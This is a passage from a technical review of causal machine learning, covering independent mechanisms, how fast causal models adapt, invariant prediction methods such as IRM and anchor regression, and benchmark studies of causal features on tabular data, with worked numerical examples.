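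Domain adaptation uses a few labelled examples from a new setting to adjust a model trained in another. It improved scores by an average of 5.18 points on 22 causal tasks and 1.26 on 11 anticausal ones (p = 0.023). Jin and colleagues count this as support too, because they expect P(Y|X) to stay the same in causal tasks and so make adaptation easier. But if P(Y|X) had stayed the same, the unadapted model used as the baseline should already have done fairly well, leaving less to gain. The larger improvement on causal tasks is therefore hard to interpret. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that the amount of research on each task may have affected both comparisons, and that the published results may be a biased selection.

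The researchers had more control in an experiment with a simple cipher that replaces every letter with the one 13 places further on. Applying the cipher twice restores the original, so English and ciphertext are symmetrical without noise. The researchers made one dataset with noise in the ciphertext and another with noise in the English, and treated the noisy side as the effect. On BLEU, a translation score from 0 to 100, unlabelled data added 1.8 and 4.1 points in the causal direction and 38 points in both anticausal cases. Part of this difference may come from the method, which used the unlabelled text to train the network to remove noise from sentences. Only the anticausal tasks require removing noise.

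Jin and colleagues also looked for the asymmetry in the data itself. If cause and mechanism share no information, encoding the cause first and then the effect given the cause should take no more bits than the reverse order. The shortest possible code length, called Kolmogorov complexity, cannot be computed, so they used neural networks as compressors. A network trains on the first part of the data, its predictions determine how many bits the next part needs, and that part then joins the training data. For five of six sets of translations, starting with the original language gave the shorter code. With sentences translated from English into Spanish, for instance, starting with English took 2,080 kilobits and starting with Spanish took 2,427.

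If chance alone decided each result, the original language would come out ahead at least five times out of six with a probability of 11 per cent. For English and French, starting with English gave the shorter code whichever language was the original, so a difference between the languages or the networks may have had a larger effect than the causal direction. For the other two language pairs, the order that gave the shorter code changed with the direction of translation.

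### From independence to robustness

In the medical example, one mechanism changed, we knew which one, and we knew the other exactly. The ICM principle guarantees none of this.

Independent mechanisms can still change at the same time. The second population may also have a related infection that triggers false positives and lowers the specificity to 85 per cent. If we updated only the prevalence, we would report a 67 per cent chance of disease after a positive result, when the true figure is 40 per cent. To rule this out, we need either the assumption that few mechanisms change at once, called the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, or data that show what changed. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, propose conditional independence tests to detect such changes. In our example, we would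 check whether people with the same disease status test positive equally often in both populations. In the two medical applications they studied, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues found more complex shifts than researchers often assume.

Independence also doesn't help when the mechanism we want to predict is the one that changed. Suppose a laboratory wants to know how often ill people will test positive, and the manufacturer replaces the test with a new one. The laboratory's figures on prevalence are still valid, but because the mechanisms are independent, they contain no information about the new test. Somebody has to try it on people whose disease status is known. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) points out that changes in P(Y|X) are common in tabular data, where important variables are often missing. The original data may then reveal little about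 the new setting.

Finally, a mechanism can stay the same but be poorly estimated. If we estimated the sensitivity from 1,000 people in the first population, only about ten would have been ill. Suppose seven of the ten tested positive, so we estimated the sensitivity at 70 per cent when it is really 90. (With ten ill people, the estimate is this low or lower about 7 per cent of the time.) In the first population, we would predict a positive rate of 5.65 per cent instead of 5.85, an error too small to notice. In the second population, we would predict 11.5 per cent instead of 13.5. The error is ten times as large because ill people are ten times as common.

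Schölkopf and colleagues give the same warning about covariate shift. A learning method biased towards simple functions will produce one that fits well where the training inputs were common. If the level of a substance in the blood rises slowly until the age of 60 and steeply afterwards, a straight line may fit a young population almost perfectly and fail in an older one, even though the relation between age and the substance is the same in both. One remedy is to give the few older people in the training data more weight. This requires knowing the ages in the new population, so unlabelled inputs can be useful even in causal prediction, although they contain no information about the mechanism. Reweighting won't help if the training data contain no older people.

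### How fast each factorisation adapts

In the medical example, updating the causal factorisation took one new number, while updating the reverse factorisation took three. The difference grows with the number of categories. If cause A and effect B each have ten possible values, P(A) has 9 free parameters, because the ten probabilities must add up to one. P(B|A) has 9 for each value of A, 90 in total. When only P(A) changes, the causal model must relearn 9 parameters, while the reverse model may have to relearn all 99.

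Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, use this count to argue that a causal model should adapt faster. Their models learn by gradient steps, each of which adjusts the parameters to make the latest example more probable. They prove that the average adjustment is zero for any module that has the right causal parents and has correctly learned a mechanism that hasn't changed. So apart from random fluctuations, only the modules for changed mechanisms have to change. They note that the advantage would be smaller if P(B|A) had changed instead. The causal model would then have up to 90 parameters to relearn, compared with 99 for the other model.

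The experiment used ten categories and 100 artificial training distributions, with 100 random changes to P(A) for each distribution. Both models started with an accurate fit to the training distribution. The causal model adapted faster, with the largest difference in the first 10 to 20 examples, but the two eventually performed equally well. The advantage therefore matters when data from the new setting are scarce.

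They then used the speed of adaptation to infer the causal direction. An adjustable number represented the degree of belief that A causes B, and it rose whenever the A → B model predicted the new examples better than the B → A model as both adapted. The belief started at 50 per cent and approached certainty within 500 changes of distribution, all of them changes to the cause, whether the variables had 10 categories or 100.

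### When the reverse model adapts faster

Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, object that counting parameters doesn't settle the matter, because the usual guarantees for gradient learning don't depend on how many parameters have to change. They depend on how far the parameters have to move. After T examples, the expected error of the averaged parameters is at most

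(δ/c + cB²) / (2√T)

Here δ is the squared distance between the starting parameters and the best ones for the new distribution, c sets the size of the steps, and B limits the size of the gradient. Since B is the same for both models, their upper limits differ mainly because of δ. An upper limit is not a prediction, but in the paper's experiments, models that started closer to the best parameters tended to adapt faster.

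The parameters are logarithms of probabilities up to a constant, so for the medical test we can measure distances in log-odds. The rise in prevalence multiplies the odds of disease by 11, which moves the causal model's one changed parameter by 2.4. In the reverse model, the odds of disease after a positive result and after a negative one both rise by a factor of 11, so two parameters move by 2.4 each. The overall positive rate moves too. Le Priol and colleagues prove in general that if P(cause) changes and each variable has K categories, δ is at least K times as large for the reverse model as for the causal model.

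When the effect changes, the result can go either way. In the case they analyse, an intervention gives the effect a new distribution that no longer depends on the cause. A faulty test that returns results at random would do this. These are the squared distances for the medical example, starting from a prevalence of 1 per cent:

| Change | Causal model | Reverse model |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence rises to 10 per cent | 5.7 | 12.3 |
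| Faulty test, positive for 50 per cent of people | 13.5 | 21.1 |
| Faulty test, positive for 5 per cent of people | 26.4 | 13.5 |

In the last row the reverse model is closer. About 6 per cent of all results were positive before the fault, so its overall positive rate is already nearly right, and it mostly has to learn that the result is now unrelated to the disease. The causal model has to lower the positive rate among the ill from 90 per cent to 5 per cent. With these numbers, the reverse model is closer whenever the faulty test is positive for fewer than about 20 per cent of people.

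The reverse model's advantage is clearest if cause and effect were already independent before the intervention. It then has to change only P(effect), while the causal model has to change every row of P(effect|cause).

Le Priol and colleagues compared the two models on 100 artificial distributions with 20 categories. They first drew P(cause) and each row of P(effect|cause) uniformly from all possible distributions, as Bengio and colleagues had done. The causal model adapted faster after changes to the cause, and the reverse model adapted faster after changes to the effect. The causal model's advantage was larger, so it was faster on average when both kinds of change were equally common.

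This way of generating data makes the direction easy to find even without a change of distribution. The effect's distribution is an average of many random rows, so it tends to be more even than the cause's. With ten categories, always naming the more evenly distributed variable as the effect would be wrong only about once in a thousand times. Le Priol and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with distributions that don't favour either direction. The causal model now had only a slight advantage after changes to the cause, and neither model had one after changes to the effect. When they averaged over both kinds of change, the much larger errors from changes to the effect hid this advantage.

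Counting parameters also gives the wrong answer when a single row of P(effect|cause) changes, as when a test loses sensitivity but keeps its specificity. With K categories, the causal model has about K parameters to change and the reverse model about K² + K, yet the distances are similar, and the experiments showed no significant advantage for the causal model. For normally distributed variables with a linear relation, the causal model adapted slightly faster after changes to the cause and no faster after changes to the effect. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) applies the same analysis to graphs that also contain a sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex. If only the distribution of that attribute changes, both models have the same distance to cover. In other cases the causal model has a shorter distance to cover, sometimes only under further conditions.

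### Larger graphs

With more than two variables, a model can be partly causal. Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*, generated artificial data from graphs with 10 and 20 variables and trained models to predict each variable from others. Every model had one small network per variable. In the causal model, each network received only its variable's direct causes as input. Other models used only the variable's direct effects, or both causes and effects, and the models the paper calls monolithic used all the other variables. The researchers then intervened on one variable at a time, giving it a random value regardless of its causes.

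After an intervention, the models with restricted inputs adapted considerably faster than the monolithic ones, but the causal model was only slightly faster than the other restricted models. Much of the gain may therefore come from having few inputs rather than from having the causal ones. The causal model's adjustments were mostly confined to the network for the manipulated variable, while the monolithic models also changed many networks whose mechanisms had stayed the same. With few new examples, the causal model adapted even faster when only the affected network could change.

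Without adaptation, the model that used both causes and effects had the best average score, ahead of the causal model, because effects contain information about their causes and an intervention on one variable leaves most of the others' effects intact. But models that used effects as inputs could fail badly when predicting the direct causes of the manipulated variable, because its value no longer depended on them. The causal model's predictions for those variables stayed about as good as before. In the medical example, a model that predicts disease from both smoking and the test result is normally more accurate than one that uses smoking alone, but a faulty batch of tests affects only the first.

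## Finding stable relations by comparing environments

Someone building a predictor usually doesn't know which inputs are causes of the target and which are effects. If the training data come from several environments and each record is labeled with its environment, they can fit the same relation in each one and see whether it changes. The earlier comparison of hospitals used such differences to find a causal direction. Here the aim is to find an invariant predictor, one whose relation to the target stays the same across environments.

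Shuffling the data makes this comparison impossible. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives MNIST as an example. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. This brought the two distributions closer but discarded the information about what stays the same from one writer to another.

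### A cause, a target and an effect

Suppose we want to predict a patient's temperature, Y, from the severity of an infection, X_1, and a thermometer reading, X_2. The causal graph is X_1 → Y → X_2, and the model, adapted from Arjovsky and colleagues, is

Y := X_1 + U_Y

X_2 := Y + U_2

All variables are measured from their averages. X_1 and U_Y both have variance s, which differs between environments. U_2 is the thermometer's error and has variance v, which is 1 for now. Least-squares regression gives these coefficients:

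| Inputs | Environment with s = 1 | Environment with s = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| X_1 | 1 | 1 |
| X_2 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| X_1 and X_2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 |

Only the regression on the cause is the same in both environments. The coefficient in the regression on X_2 alone is 2s/(2s + 1), the share of the variation in readings that comes from real temperature differences, so it rises with s. If we pooled equal amounts of data from both environments, the regression on both inputs would give weights of 0.29 and 0.71, and we could not tell from these two numbers that the weights differ between environments.

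Using only the stable relation can make predictions less accurate. A predictor trained on both inputs at s = 1 is (X_1 + X_2)/2, and its error on each patient is half the difference between U_Y and U_2. If the thermometer's error has variance v at test time, this predictor's mean squared error is (1 + v)/4. The causal predictor, which uses X_1 alone, has a mean squared error of 1. With the original thermometers (v = 1), the unstable predictor has half the error of the causal one, and the causal predictor is better only when v exceeds 3.

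The causal predictor can do worse even when the coefficients change. In the environment with s = 4, (X_1 + X_2)/2 has the wrong weights, but its error is 1.25, compared with 4 for X_1 alone. In general, the causal predictor has the smaller error only if v is more than 3s, so the better choice depends on the size of the thermometer's error relative to the variation that severity leaves unexplained.

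### Worst cases and bounded shifts

The case for the causal predictor is strongest when we don't know how large the changes will be. If a linear causal model generates the data, the causal coefficients have the smallest worst-case squared error across all interventions, however strong, on the inputs but not on the target. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) state this result in *Anchor regression* and credit it to Rojas-Carulla and colleagues.

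The reason is short. If the causal coefficients are β_j and a predictor uses b_j, its error on one item is

U_Y + Σ_j (β_j − b_j) X_j

If any b_j differs from β_j, an intervention can make the error arbitrarily large by setting X_j to an extreme enough value. If b_j = β_j for every input, the only remaining error is U_Y. In the thermometer example, this rules out any weight on X_2, because a broken device might show a million degrees.

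Real thermometers don't do this, and if v has any limit, giving X_2 some weight lowers the worst-case error. Suppose s = 1 and v can be at most 9. The predictor 0.9X_1 + 0.1X_2 then has an error of at most 0.9, compared with 1 for X_1 alone. Rothenhäusler and colleagues likewise object that exact invariance is too conservative because changes are seldom arbitrarily large.

Their compromise, anchor regression, uses a variable A that comes from outside the system and makes the data vary, such as the hospital. It splits each prediction error into a part that A can predict linearly and a remainder, and minimises

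E[(remainder)²] + γ E[(part predictable from A)²]

If A is a hospital label, the predictable part is the average error at each hospital. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares, and a higher γ puts more weight on errors that differ systematically between hospitals.

Suppose again that s = 1 and v = 1, but that the thermometers read 1 degree too high in half of the hospitals and 1 degree too low in the rest. Anchor regression then gives X_2 a weight of 1/(2 + γ) and X_1 the remaining weight. The mean squared errors in new hospitals are:

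| Size of the thermometers' bias | Least squares (γ = 1) | Anchor regression (γ = 9) | X_1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree, as in training | 0.67 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 3 degrees | 1.56 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 10 degrees | 11.67 | 1.66 | 1 |

With γ = 9, the predictor has the smallest worst-case error of any linear predictor for biases of up to 3 degrees, which is √γ times the bias in training. As γ grows, the weight on X_2 approaches zero and the predictor approaches the causal one. But choosing γ means guessing how large future shifts will be.

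Anchor regression needs weaker assumptions than the usual ways of estimating causal effects, because it allows the hospital to influence temperature directly or through hidden causes. When the hospital does so, the method cannot recover the causal coefficients, but its predictions are still protected against shifts larger than those the training hospitals produced, if they are of the same kind.

### Testing every set of inputs

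To find the causes themselves, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, test every possible set of inputs. They assume that for some set S*, the target is a linear function of the inputs in S* plus noise, with the same coefficients and the same noise distribution in every environment. In a linear causal model the direct causes of Y are such a set, provided that no environment intervenes on Y itself. The procedure, invariant causal prediction, has two steps:

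1. For each set of inputs, test whether one regression with one distribution of errors fits all the environments.
2. Keep only the inputs that belong to every set that passes.

Suppose that the variance of X_1 is 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, while U_Y and U_2 have variance 1 in both. With enough data, the results for the four possible sets are:

| Inputs | First environment | Second environment | Result |
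|---|---|---|---|
| None | Variance of Y is 2 | Variance of Y is 5 | Fails |
| X_1 | Coefficient 1, error 1 | Coefficient 1, error 1 | Passes |
| X_2 | Coefficient 0.67 | Coefficient 0.83 | Fails |
| X_1 and X_2 | Coefficients 0.5 and 0.5, error 0.5 | Coefficients 0.5 and 0.5, error 0.5 | Passes |

The set with only X_1 passes. The set with both inputs also passes because the thermometers are equally accurate in the two environments. X_1 is the only input that appears in both sets, so the procedure correctly identifies it as a cause.

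If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α the procedure names no input outside S*. This is because S* passes its own test with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it does, the inputs common to all passing sets must lie within it. The guarantee holds even if no one knows what differed between the environments. But the procedure may miss causes or name none. For example, if only the thermometers differed, Y would have the same distribution in both environments, so the empty set would pass and no input would belong to every passing set.

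With a single environment, the method never identifies any causes. Merging environments therefore can't increase the number of causes the method can identify and may reduce it, although each test then has more data. Peters and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. They also allow splitting a single dataset into artificial environments, but only by a variable that is not an effect of the target, such as one recorded before it.

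Gene-knockout experiments illustrate the idea. The activity of one gene varied more in the experiments than in ordinary observations, so the empty set of predictors failed the invariance test. After accounting for the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant, which makes the second gene a plausible cause of the first gene's activity.

With 20 inputs, the method has more than a million sets to test. It also requires the noise in Y to stay the same across environments. The original example violates this requirement because U_Y has variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. X_1 has the right coefficient in both, but the prediction errors have different variances, so no set passes.

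### Learning features that stay stable

When the inputs are pixels, no set of them causes anything we would want to predict, so Arjovsky and colleagues learn the features as well. A network Φ turns the input into features, and a final layer w turns the features into a prediction. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) minimises the total error over Φ and w, on the condition that the same w is the best final layer for those features in every environment.

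This is hard to compute, so in practice they let Φ produce the whole prediction and fix w as the number 1. If R_e is the average error in environment e, they minimise

Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ (slope of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²]

The slope is zero if multiplying every prediction by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the error. For the predictor (X_1 + X_2)/2, the best multiplier is 1 at s = 1 but 1.14 at s = 4, so IRM penalizes it. For X_1, the best multiplier is 1 in both environments. Of all weighted sums of the two inputs, only X_1 and the constant prediction of zero avoid the penalty in both environments, and X_1 has the smaller error. IRM thus solves the example on which invariant causal prediction fails, because IRM requires only the average of Y given the features to be stable and lets the noise vary.

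If only the variance of X_1 changes, however, (X_1 + X_2)/2 is the best predictor in both environments and has half the error of X_1, so it is IRM's solution. Invariant causal prediction would select only X_1. IRM keeps any relation that has been stable so far, and the training environments contain no evidence that thermometers can differ.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a classifier that relies on shape can be at most 75 per cent accurate. They also coloured each digit red or green, so that the colour matched the label for 80 per cent of images in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other, and 10 per cent in the test environment. A network trained on the pooled data was 87.4 per cent accurate in training and 17.1 per cent in the test. IRM was 70.8 per cent accurate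 in training and 66.9 per cent in the test, where a network trained only on grey images scored 73.0 per cent.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" (IRM) proves that a linear IRM predictor that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments, including unseen ones, if there are enough training environments and they differ in enough ways. With 100 input dimensions and 10 learned features, this requires about 100 training environments. The paper describes this number as pessimistic because two were enough for Colored MNIST, but attempts to prove a similar result for nonlinear networks did not succeed.

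### An objective derived from the ICM principle

In *Learning Robust Models Using the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms*, Müller, Schmier and colleagues (2020) assume that environments differ only because some mechanisms other than the target's own have been replaced. By the ICM principle, these replacements do not change the target's mechanism, so at least one stable predictor exists.

In the simplest version, a network f predicts Y from X, and the residual is R = Y − f(X). They minimise

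max_e E[(Y_e − f(X_e))²] + λ × dependence between R and (f(X), E)

where E is the environment. The first term is the error in the worst training environment. The second uses a statistical measure that is zero only if the residual is independent of the prediction and the environment together. They prove that when this holds, Y is independent of the environment given the prediction. A more general version replaces the subtraction with an invertible network, so that the noise need not simply add to the prediction.

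Like IRM, the method keeps an effect of Y if its relation to Y is the same in all the training environments. Müller and colleagues intend this, because a thermometer that works equally well everywhere is a useful input for predicting temperature. To recover exactly the direct causes of Y, they need to assume, among other conditions, that the environment acts directly on every direct effect of Y.

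The test used artificial data from a graph with six variables, with each variable as the target in turn, giving 1,365 settings. Each model trained on three environments and predicted in a fourth. Errors in the table are scaled so that 1 is the error of a network given only the true causes and tested on new data from the training environments. The first number is the median error in the unseen environment, and the number in brackets is the 95th percentile across settings.

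| Method | Linear mechanisms | Mechanisms with a kink (ReLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training on all inputs | 1.79 (3.84) | 2.01 (3.62) |
| Invariant causal prediction | 0.99 (25.7) | 4.37 (23.49) |
| Müller and colleagues, all inputs available | 1.05 (1.52) | 1.15 (1.54) |
| Müller and colleagues, with selection of inputs | 1.02 (1.56) | 1.03 (4.32) |
| Network with only the true causes | 1.06 (1.89) | 1.07 (2.15) |

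The new method roughly halved the median error of pooled training. Selecting inputs lowered the median slightly more. With the kinked mechanisms, however, its bad cases were worse than those of pooled training, presumably because it sometimes selected the wrong inputs. Even the network given the true causes had some large errors, because an unseen environment may contain values far outside the training data.

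The experiment's design kept the target's mechanism the same in every environment, so the results show how well the method works when its assumptions are true. On Colored MNIST, the method reached 68.5 per cent accuracy in the unseen environment, close to IRM's result.

### Stable combinations of unstable features

Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether some unstable predictors would meet both of IRM's requirements, low error and invariance in training. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) examines a related question. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski prove that unstable predictors meeting both requirements are common when there are few environments. In their model, each item has a label of +1 or −1, some features whose relation to the label never changes, and d_e features whose relation to it differs between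 environments.

Suppose there are two unstable features, each with variance 1. For items with label +1, they average 2 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 2 in the second. (For label −1 the signs are reversed.) Their sum averages 3 in both environments. A classifier that uses only the sum satisfies IRM's condition and is right about 98 per cent of the time in training. A classifier that uses only a stable feature with an average of 1 and the same variance would be right only 84 per cent of the time. If the two unstable features averaged −1 and −2 in a third environment, the classifier that uses their sum would be wrong 98 per cent of the time.

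Training on the third environment as well would usually have ruled out such combinations. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, in the linear case, the solution to IRM is the best stable predictor if and only if there are more environments than unstable features. Photographs may have thousands of unstable features, but researchers seldom have more than a handful of environments.

For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the unstable features on nearly all the training data and uses them everywhere else. Its IRM penalty is close to zero, and in high dimensions distinguishing it from a truly stable predictor would take an enormous sample. In a sufficiently different environment, it makes the same predictions on almost every input as a predictor trained on the pooled data. If the unstable relations are reversed there, it can be wrong more than 97 per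 cent of the time. The proof shows that such a predictor exists and that IRM's objective doesn't exclude it, but not that a network would learn it in practice. They extend all their results to several variants of IRM.

### Comparison with pooled training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, compared it with ordinary pooled training on real images (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). Their test suite, DomainBed, contained seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained 45,900 networks with nine methods, always holding out one domain for testing.

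Every method has settings to choose, such as λ in IRM, and the choice would ideally depend on how well the model does in the new domain, which nobody can know in advance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore tried three ways of choosing. The table gives average accuracies in per cent:

| Data used to choose the settings | Pooled training, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Best method, all datasets | Pooled training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
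|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out items from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Items from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method beat pooled training by more than one point on average. IRM had a large advantage only on Colored MNIST, and only when the experimenters used data from the test domain to choose the settings. For the environment with reversed colours, this is because validation data from the other two environments favour a model that relies on colour. In those two, colour predicts the label for 85 per cent of images on average, and shape for at most 75 per cent.

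Pooled training also did better here than in earlier publications. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this mainly to larger networks, careful tuning and data augmentation (training on randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of the images). Augmentation can itself create invariance, because a network trained on images of each object in many colours is less likely to rely on colour.

The comparison provides less evidence about data in which the relation to the target changes. According to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, the domain in six of the seven datasets changes the pictures but probably not the correct label for a given picture. This resembles covariate shift, where one can keep the old prediction rule. Arjovsky and colleagues had suggested that pooled training should do well when people label pictures by looking at them. They expected more from IRM when the label comes from another source,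 such as a biopsy result that the model must predict from an X-ray. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz name medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test.

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) addresses the restriction of IRM's main guarantee to linear models, and *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) applies the IRM perspective to learning without labels. The 2026 theorem of Montagna and Locatello also rests on invariance. IRM and the method of Müller and colleagues succeeded most clearly on artificial data, where the experimenters chose which relations would change and made sure that these already differed between the training environments. With real data, researchers have to judge in advance which relations are likely to change, and tests on real tables have mostly relied on causal features selected by hand.

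## Causal and non-causal predictors on real tabular data

If causal relations are more stable than others, a model that uses only the causes of its target should predict more accurately in a new environment than one that uses every available feature. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on sixteen real datasets and found none in which the causal features gave more accurate predictions in the new environment.

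### Sixteen prediction tasks

Each task is a yes/no question, such as whether a person earns more than 56,000 dollars, votes in a presidential election or dies during a hospital stay. Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark for distribution shift in tables, which also defines their training and new domains. The new domain is New England for income, the South for voting, people without a high school diploma for unemployment, and patients on Medicare for hospital deaths.

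Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, using published research and advice from a doctor. They call a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the target and the target is very unlikely to affect it. The arguably causal features include these and any others that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may also affect them. Anticausal features are effects of the target. In the income task, only age, sex, race and place of birth count as causal. Education is arguably causal because it raises income, but income may also affect education, which costs money.

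For each set of features, they trained 12 kinds of model, or 23 if the task had several training domains. These included boosted decision trees, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift. They tried 50 settings for each kind and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training domain. The main comparison required training about 42,000 models.

### Predicting diabetes

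The diabetes task uses 1,444,176 responses to an American health survey. The models train on white respondents and then make predictions for Black, Asian, Native American and other respondents. There are 25 features:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Sex, education, marital status, having smoked at least 100 cigarettes |
| Arguably causal only | 13 | Body mass index, income, diet, exercise |
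| Anticausal | 6 | High blood pressure, heart disease, stroke |
| Other | 2 | State, year of the survey |

Always predicting "no diabetes" is about 87 per cent accurate for white respondents and 4.7 points less accurate for the others, who have diabetes more often. The models did only slightly better. All the plotted accuracies lie between about 87 and 88 per cent in the training domain and between about 82 and 84 per cent in the new one, so the advantage of using all 25 features was roughly a point at most.

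Accuracy doesn't capture much of what a model has learned here, because it depends only on whether the estimated risk is above or below 50 per cent. If a model using the four causal features estimates one person's risk of diabetes at 8 per cent and another's at 25 per cent, the best guess for both is still "no diabetes". In seven of the sixteen tasks, models with only the causal features gave nearly everyone the same answer. When such a model loses accuracy in a new domain, the loss reflects a change in how common the outcome is, so it doesn't show whether the relation between causes and target has changed.

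Nastl and Hardt therefore also used balanced accuracy, and their conclusions stayed the same. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers among people with the outcome and the share among people without it, so a model that gives everyone the same answer scores 50 per cent, however common the outcome is.

The change in prevalence is also fairly small. The accuracies imply that about 13 per cent of white respondents and 17 or 18 per cent of the others have diabetes, so the odds rise by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 11 in the earlier medical test example. If diabetes affects blood pressure similarly in all these groups, a model that infers diabetes from high blood pressure needs only a small correction.

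The four causal features are far from a complete list of the causes of diabetes. The data for this task have no column for age, although the risk of diabetes rises with age. Body mass index is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can lead to weight gain.

### Accuracy in the training domain and the new one

In all sixteen tasks, using all the features gave the highest accuracy in both domains, up to the margin of error. The arguably causal features also did at least as well as the smaller causal set in every task.

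Using only the causal features generally did not reduce the drop in accuracy between domains either. The drop was significantly smaller with all features in seven tasks, and smaller with the causal features only for hospital deaths, where the model predicted the majority answer. The drops with all features and with the arguably causal ones were indistinguishable in fifteen tasks. The remaining features therefore improved accuracy without making it noticeably less stable.

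Five tasks had features that Nastl and Hardt regard as anticausal, meaning that they are effects of the target. Models using only these features did no better than a constant prediction in the training domain, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding these features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

In the eight tasks with enough training domains to run them, neither invariant risk minimisation nor any of four other causal methods beat an ordinary model with the arguably causal features. Algorithms that search for causes seldom found any. Invariant causal prediction found causes in one of six tasks, and the PC algorithm, which infers a causal graph from conditional independences, in four of fourteen. For diabetes, the PC algorithm identified only high blood pressure as a cause, which Nastl and Hardt consider an effect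 of the disease.

### Four possible explanations

One explanation is that experts put some features in the wrong group, and Nastl and Hardt tested this explanation more thoroughly than any other. They removed one causal feature at a time, added one feature at a time to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features in each of fourteen tasks. Almost no selection beat the full set in the new domain. These checks make it unlikely that a single misplaced feature explains the result, but they could have missed several errors at once, since the income task alone has about eight million possible subsets.

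The one exception was a task about online exercises, where models train on data from about 700 schools and predict whether pupils at ten others will answer correctly. Some models did better in the new schools without the feature that identifies the skill an exercise tests. This skill clearly affects whether a pupil answers correctly, so the exception doesn't favour causal features. Nastl and Hardt don't explain the exception, but note that the mix of skills differs considerably between the two groups of schools. The models may have learned too little about skills that were rare in training, in which case they could estimate the mechanism poorly even if it is the same in every school.

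The shifts may also be too mild to favor causal predictors. As the thermometer example showed, causal predictors can be much less accurate than others when changes are small. Nastl and Hardt trained models on 1,000 simulated examples, then shifted different groups of variables by increasing amounts. Models using all features did best except when only the effects of the target shifted, and shifted strongly.

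The researchers measured the shifts in the real datasets after the experiments. Their measure of how much the relation between features and target changed ranges from 0.01 for lead in children's blood to about 47 billion for length of stay in intensive care. With a range this wide, it's hard to tell which of the sixteen shifts are mild.

A third possibility is that the data lack some of the causes. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that they could choose only among recorded features and that hidden common causes may distort the relations they studied. Choosing different columns from the same data cannot test this. For instance, if white respondents are older on average, the risk of diabetes given sex, education, marital status and smoking, but not age, will differ between white and other respondents, even if age affects everyone in the same way.

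Finally, the target's own mechanism may differ between domains. Nastl and Hardt compare this with research on class sizes, where smaller classes may have improved results in Tennessee but helped much less in California. They add that social scientists generally don't expect causal relations to hold everywhere. Invariant causal prediction assumes there are no such differences, as do Godon, Bauvin and colleagues (2023) in *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines*. Nastl and Hardt did not test this explanation separately, and their measure of changed relations cannot distinguish a changed mechanism from missing causes.

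The result is evidence against the practical advice to discard every feature that is not a cause of the target. For tables like these, Nastl and Hardt recommend training the best possible model on all available features. They suggest this may work because, if the domains contain the same kinds of people and differ only by covariate shift, the best predictor for one is also the best for the others.

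These results don't count against the ICM principle, since independent mechanisms alone don't guarantee accurate predictions after a shift. Nastl and Hardt also didn't train separate modules on data from separate mechanisms, so their experiments provide no evidence about whether such modules are independent. They say their findings don't contradict causal theory, and they caution against applying them too broadly to causal inference.

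### Whether the benchmarks could have favoured causal features

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examined three of the datasets where causal features had done worst. It found that many of the features labelled causal had the least stable relations to the target, including race and place of birth in the income task. Many of the non-causal features had hardly changed, so a model that used them could be expected to do well.

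They conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified these features or lacked data on hidden common causes. But a real difference in mechanism could produce the same pattern, for instance if racial discrimination in pay varies between regions. The plots also show one feature at a time, whereas the ICM principle concerns the target given all its causes. For example, people born in the same country may have different levels of education in New England and in California, which would change the relation between birthplace and income even if the full mechanism were the same.

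Machlanski and colleagues add a small simulation in which the target is

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r stands for the non-causal ones, and a and b are fixed weights. The number s is 1 in training. When it stays at 1, the model with all features does better, and when it becomes −1, the causal model does. Suppose that r is a single feature with weight 1, that r and the noise both have variance 1, and that r is unrelated to x. With unlimited training data, the mean squared errors are:

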